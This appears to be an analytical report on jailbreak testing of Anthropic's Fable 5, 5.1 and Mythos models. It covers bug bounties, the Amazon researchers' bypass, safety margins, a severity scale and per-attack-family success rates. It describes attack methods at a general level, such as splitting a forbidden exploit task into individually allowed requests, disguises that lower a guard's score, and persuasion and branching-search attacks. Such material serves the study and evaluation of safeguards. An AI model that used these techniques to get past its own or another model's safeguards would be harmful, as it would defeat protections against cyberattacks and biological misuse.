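Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyber defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). In fewer than 5% of sessions, a safeguard was triggered and Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

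Before the launch, an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, and found two jailbreaks that each worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. Fable 5 also refused all of another outside tester's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, both those sent plainly and those using 30 public jailbreak techniques.

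The bounty's participants found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, so we can be 95% confident that similar people would find fewer than one per 330 hours on average. Experts may do better. Anthropic said at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information from Fable 5 on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that Pliny had only bypassed the model's own refusals while the separate safeguards kept running, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company added that some of the answers came from other models and the rest contained only general, public information.

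Getting past the model's refusals defeats one layer of the safeguards. If an answer still reaches the user, either the other layers missed something harmful or the answer was harmless, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which by reading it. SecurityWeek reports no independent review of the answers, so the claim remains untested.

The US government acted on a different report. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

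### The dispute over the Amazon report

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read a copy of the report that Anthropic gave her. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her.

The programmer Simon Willison quotes Moussouris's account on his blog. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then worked by hand to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She called this ordinary defensive work and argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

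Anthropic made a similar case, saying that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. It also argued that if governments withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks, developers would have to stop releasing new ones.

The government's position is known mostly second-hand. Willison quotes an Axios report that listed making Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak as one way to end the dispute, while noting that this might not be achievable. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change of attitude might otherwise be enough. No developer has made its models impossible to jailbreak, and Anthropic said at launch that it probably couldn't.

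Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but not how much the technique could have given them. The code contained known or planted flaws that other models could also find, so the exercise was a poor test of Fable 5's particular strength, which is finding flaws that other models miss. A better test would use the technique on code with very well-hidden flaws and compare the results with those of Opus 4.8 and of Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. If Fable 5 found flaws that only Mythos 5 could match, the technique would be dangerous even though Amazon's examples were harmless.

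### The safety margin

Anthropic said that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were minor. That judgement depends on how it set the model's safeguards. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The first is prohibited uses, such as building ransomware. Anthropic also blocks the second group, "high-risk dual use", which includes writing exploits, something both attackers and professional testers do. The third, "low-risk dual use", includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The fourth is benign work, such as debugging.

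The safeguards are meant to stop the first two groups, but Anthropic deliberately sets them to also block many requests from the other two. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A hypothetical example shows how the margin helps. Suppose a guard scores requests from 0 to 100, and Anthropic wants to block every request that deserves a score of 60 or more. Suppose also that a certain disguise lowers any request's score by 15 points.

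| Guard blocks scores of | Margin | Highest true score the disguise gets through | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and above | None | 74 | Those from 60 to 74 |
| 50 and above | 10 points | 64 | Those from 60 to 64 |
| 40 and above | 20 points | 54 | None |

With the widest margin, disguising a request can still get it past the safeguard, but only if it is a request the developer would have preferred to allow anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

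The example also shows the risk of loosening a guard. If the developer reduces the margin from 20 points to 10 to block fewer ordinary users, the same disguise becomes a harmful jailbreak without any new work by the attacker. Retraining can make up for this if the new guard is harder to fool, but the developer has to attack the guard again to find out.

### What the 99% figure covers

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new guard. Anthropic says the guard blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

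The 99% figure covers one technique. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested, whether anyone reworded the technique to get past the new safeguard, or how often the old safeguard had blocked it. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts aren't independent and repeated blocks might draw attention.

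Anthropic published no success rates for other attack families before and after the patch, so there is no way to calculate how much of the gain attackers could recover by switching to them. The new guard also raised more false alarms on routine coding, so it may have stopped more attacks simply by being stricter, rather than by learning to recognize them better. Distinguishing the two would require a test at matched false-alarm rates, with held-out attack families and equal effort.

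Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could do the same work on the flaws in Amazon's report. For those flaws, the patch does little to hinder attackers unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the requests. The patch would matter more if someone used the technique on flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

Anthropic reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This supports Anthropic's view that the original safeguards were good, but it is little evidence that the patch improved them, because the same praise applies to the version that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. Anthropic gives no CAISI figures that would show whether the new version was harder to break.

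### A scale for severity

The June dispute was largely about how serious the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts |
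| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Raters can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, or if an attacker could combine it with another one that is still open.

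Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

By Anthropic's account, the capability gain from the technique in the Amazon report was also zero, which would make it CJS-0. That rating would hold only for the flaws Amazon's researchers tried. If the technique could also find flaws that other models miss, it would have a capability gain, and its breadth and ease of use would count toward its rating.

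A count of new jailbreaks after a patch means little without some measure of severity. Suppose testers find one CJS-3 jailbreak and two at CJS-1 before a patch, and ten afterwards, all at CJS-1. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below but gives no exact ratio. If the ratio were five, one CJS-3 jailbreak would be as serious as 25 at CJS-1, and the total severity would fall from 27 to 10 even though the count more than tripled.

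A jailbreak's severity score can also change while the guard stays the same. The score can rise when someone publishes the jailbreak, because it becomes easier to discover, and can fall when other companies release stronger models, because its capability gain shrinks. A developer comparing two versions of a guard should therefore rate all the jailbreaks on the same date, against the same set of outside tools. It would also help if someone else did the rating, since low scores make the developer's safeguards look better.

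When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for reports of cyber jailbreaks in the model and said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. A list of submissions with their severity scores would be the best public record of what attackers tried after the patch. In its September announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic didn't say how many reports the program had received or how serious they were.

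### Looser biology guards in August

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. On 7 August, it released a retrained guard that cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, by about 85%. The change mostly helped people with everyday medical and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, but by then that model was Opus 5 rather than Opus 4.8.

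Anthropic says it checked that the new guard would still generally trigger on harmful biology and on research with both harmful and beneficial uses. The check does not show whether the guard still recognizes harmful requests when someone tries to hide them, and the announcement gives no results from jailbreak attempts.

The 85% figure measures only the benefit to users. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research, and a guard that lets through far more medical questions gives them many more harmless-looking requests to imitate. The retrained guard may well be better at telling disguised requests from harmless ones, because Anthropic consulted outside experts on its new rules.

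### Looser cyber guards in September

Customers were also unhappy with the cybersecurity safeguards. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the change both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. These aren't the same, because some interventions are correct. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. It is still not allowed to write exploits or search compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to be looking. The rule change can reduce interventions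 even if the safeguards are no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

By September, Fable 5 was therefore allowed to find flaws in source code, which was most of what Amazon's researchers had got it to do in June. Jailbreak counts for the two months are comparable only if the same rules are applied to both. Otherwise, some jailbreaks will disappear from the September count because Anthropic no longer treated them as jailbreaks.

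#### Tests after the change

This time Anthropic did attack the guards again. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes an automated attacker, a language model without safety training that acts as a human red-teamer. It can call the guarded model up to 400 times, learns when a guard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. It succeeds only if it completes a harmful task, such as a simulated ransomware attack, in a sealed test environment. Anthropic ran the attacker eight times on each of four models and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

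This is close to a fair comparison of the old and new safeguards, because both faced fresh attacks with the same limit on effort. But Fable 5.1 has stronger cyber skills than Fable 5, so an attacker who gets past its safeguards may be able to finish more tasks. The description also doesn't make clear whether Fable 5 had its June safeguards or the patched ones from July. If it had the June ones, the result would suggest that robustness was back at about its launch level, but wouldn't show whether loosening the safeguards had undone the July improvement.

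Outside teams attacked the new guards too.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 manual and automated prompts | No output that an attacker could weaponize |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, on code with known flaws | 24 scenarios | Found flaws, which the rules allow, but produced no working exploits |
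| Gray Swan's automated attacker, in chat | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two dual-use questions and no harmful ones |

These are good results, but people spent much less time on testing than they did before Fable 5's launch. They found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours, which puts the 95% upper limit on the discovery rate at about one per 25 hours, compared with one per 330 hours from the original bounty. The looser safeguards could be considerably easier for people to break, and a test this short might not detect the difference.

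Trajectory Labs' near misses are the clearest evidence in this episode of attackers working around a safeguard. The team reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work, finding and repairing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had divided a forbidden task into requests that were each allowed, without telling Fable 5.1 their purpose. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one, with a weaker model supplying the critical parts. When the testers did state the goal to Fable 5.1, the safeguards blocked them.

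Retraining the guard on these conversations would be difficult because the rules allow each request. Monitoring across conversations could help, as UK AISI recommended after its February attack, but no developer can monitor what a user does with another company's model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1, but it reports no test of this. A simple test would be to give the same people only the weaker model for the same number of hours. If they succeeded about as often, Fable 5.1 would have added little.

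Anthropic's main claim also became weaker. In June it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, and it works on a model that adds a lot to what attackers can already do. A universal jailbreak that took an expert weeks to develop might not count as critical, so the September statement could be true even if one existed. Trajectory Labs' result is more specific, but it is based on those 74 hours.

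Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its cybersecurity and biology safeguards as still strong. Organizations that need fewer restrictions can apply for Mythos through recently expanded verification programs. Verified access eases some of the pressure to loosen the public model's safeguards, because it gives security teams and biologists another way to do their work.

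### Results by attack family

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports separate results for each attack family on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Nicola Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cybersecurity. A language model without safety training wrote the adaptive and persuasive attacks. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

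| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search that develops the most promising prompts (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt (PAIR) | 7.7% | 4.7%, from a partial run | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback (PAP) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings (H4RM3L) | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

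The later figures are more reliable than those in the original version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which appeared in June. That version used a majority vote of three judges, but one of them had approved nearly every success that the attack software flagged, so a flagged success usually needed only one more vote to count.

Fixed disguises almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of the two models tested. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers did much better.

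Persuasion succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. The newer model Franco used to write the attacks on Fable 5.1 could account for part of the difference. He doubts that it explains all of it, since a stronger attacking model should have done better in every test, but the success rate of branching search on child safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. He hasn't rerun the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer model, which would settle the question.

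Fable 5 also refused more often. It gave some answer to 56% of the prompts in the two families that all three models faced, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that got an answer, branching search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, a much smaller gap than the one in the table. The gap for persuasion stayed wide, with success rates of 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

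These results apply mainly to the models' own refusals, because Franco accessed all three models through a hosted service and didn't try to reproduce the full set of safeguards in Anthropic's products. Fable's strictest guards also don't cover most of the ten categories, so the looser cyber guards can't explain the rise in persuasion.

Cybersecurity is the category closest to those guards, and attacks there rarely succeeded on either version. Across the two families, 4 attacks succeeded on Fable 5 (0.28%) and 17 on Fable 5.1 (1.17%). If the attempts were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but either the change of attacker or the new rules on vulnerability research could explain it. Requests to develop exploits, which Anthropic still blocks, never succeeded on either version but succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8.
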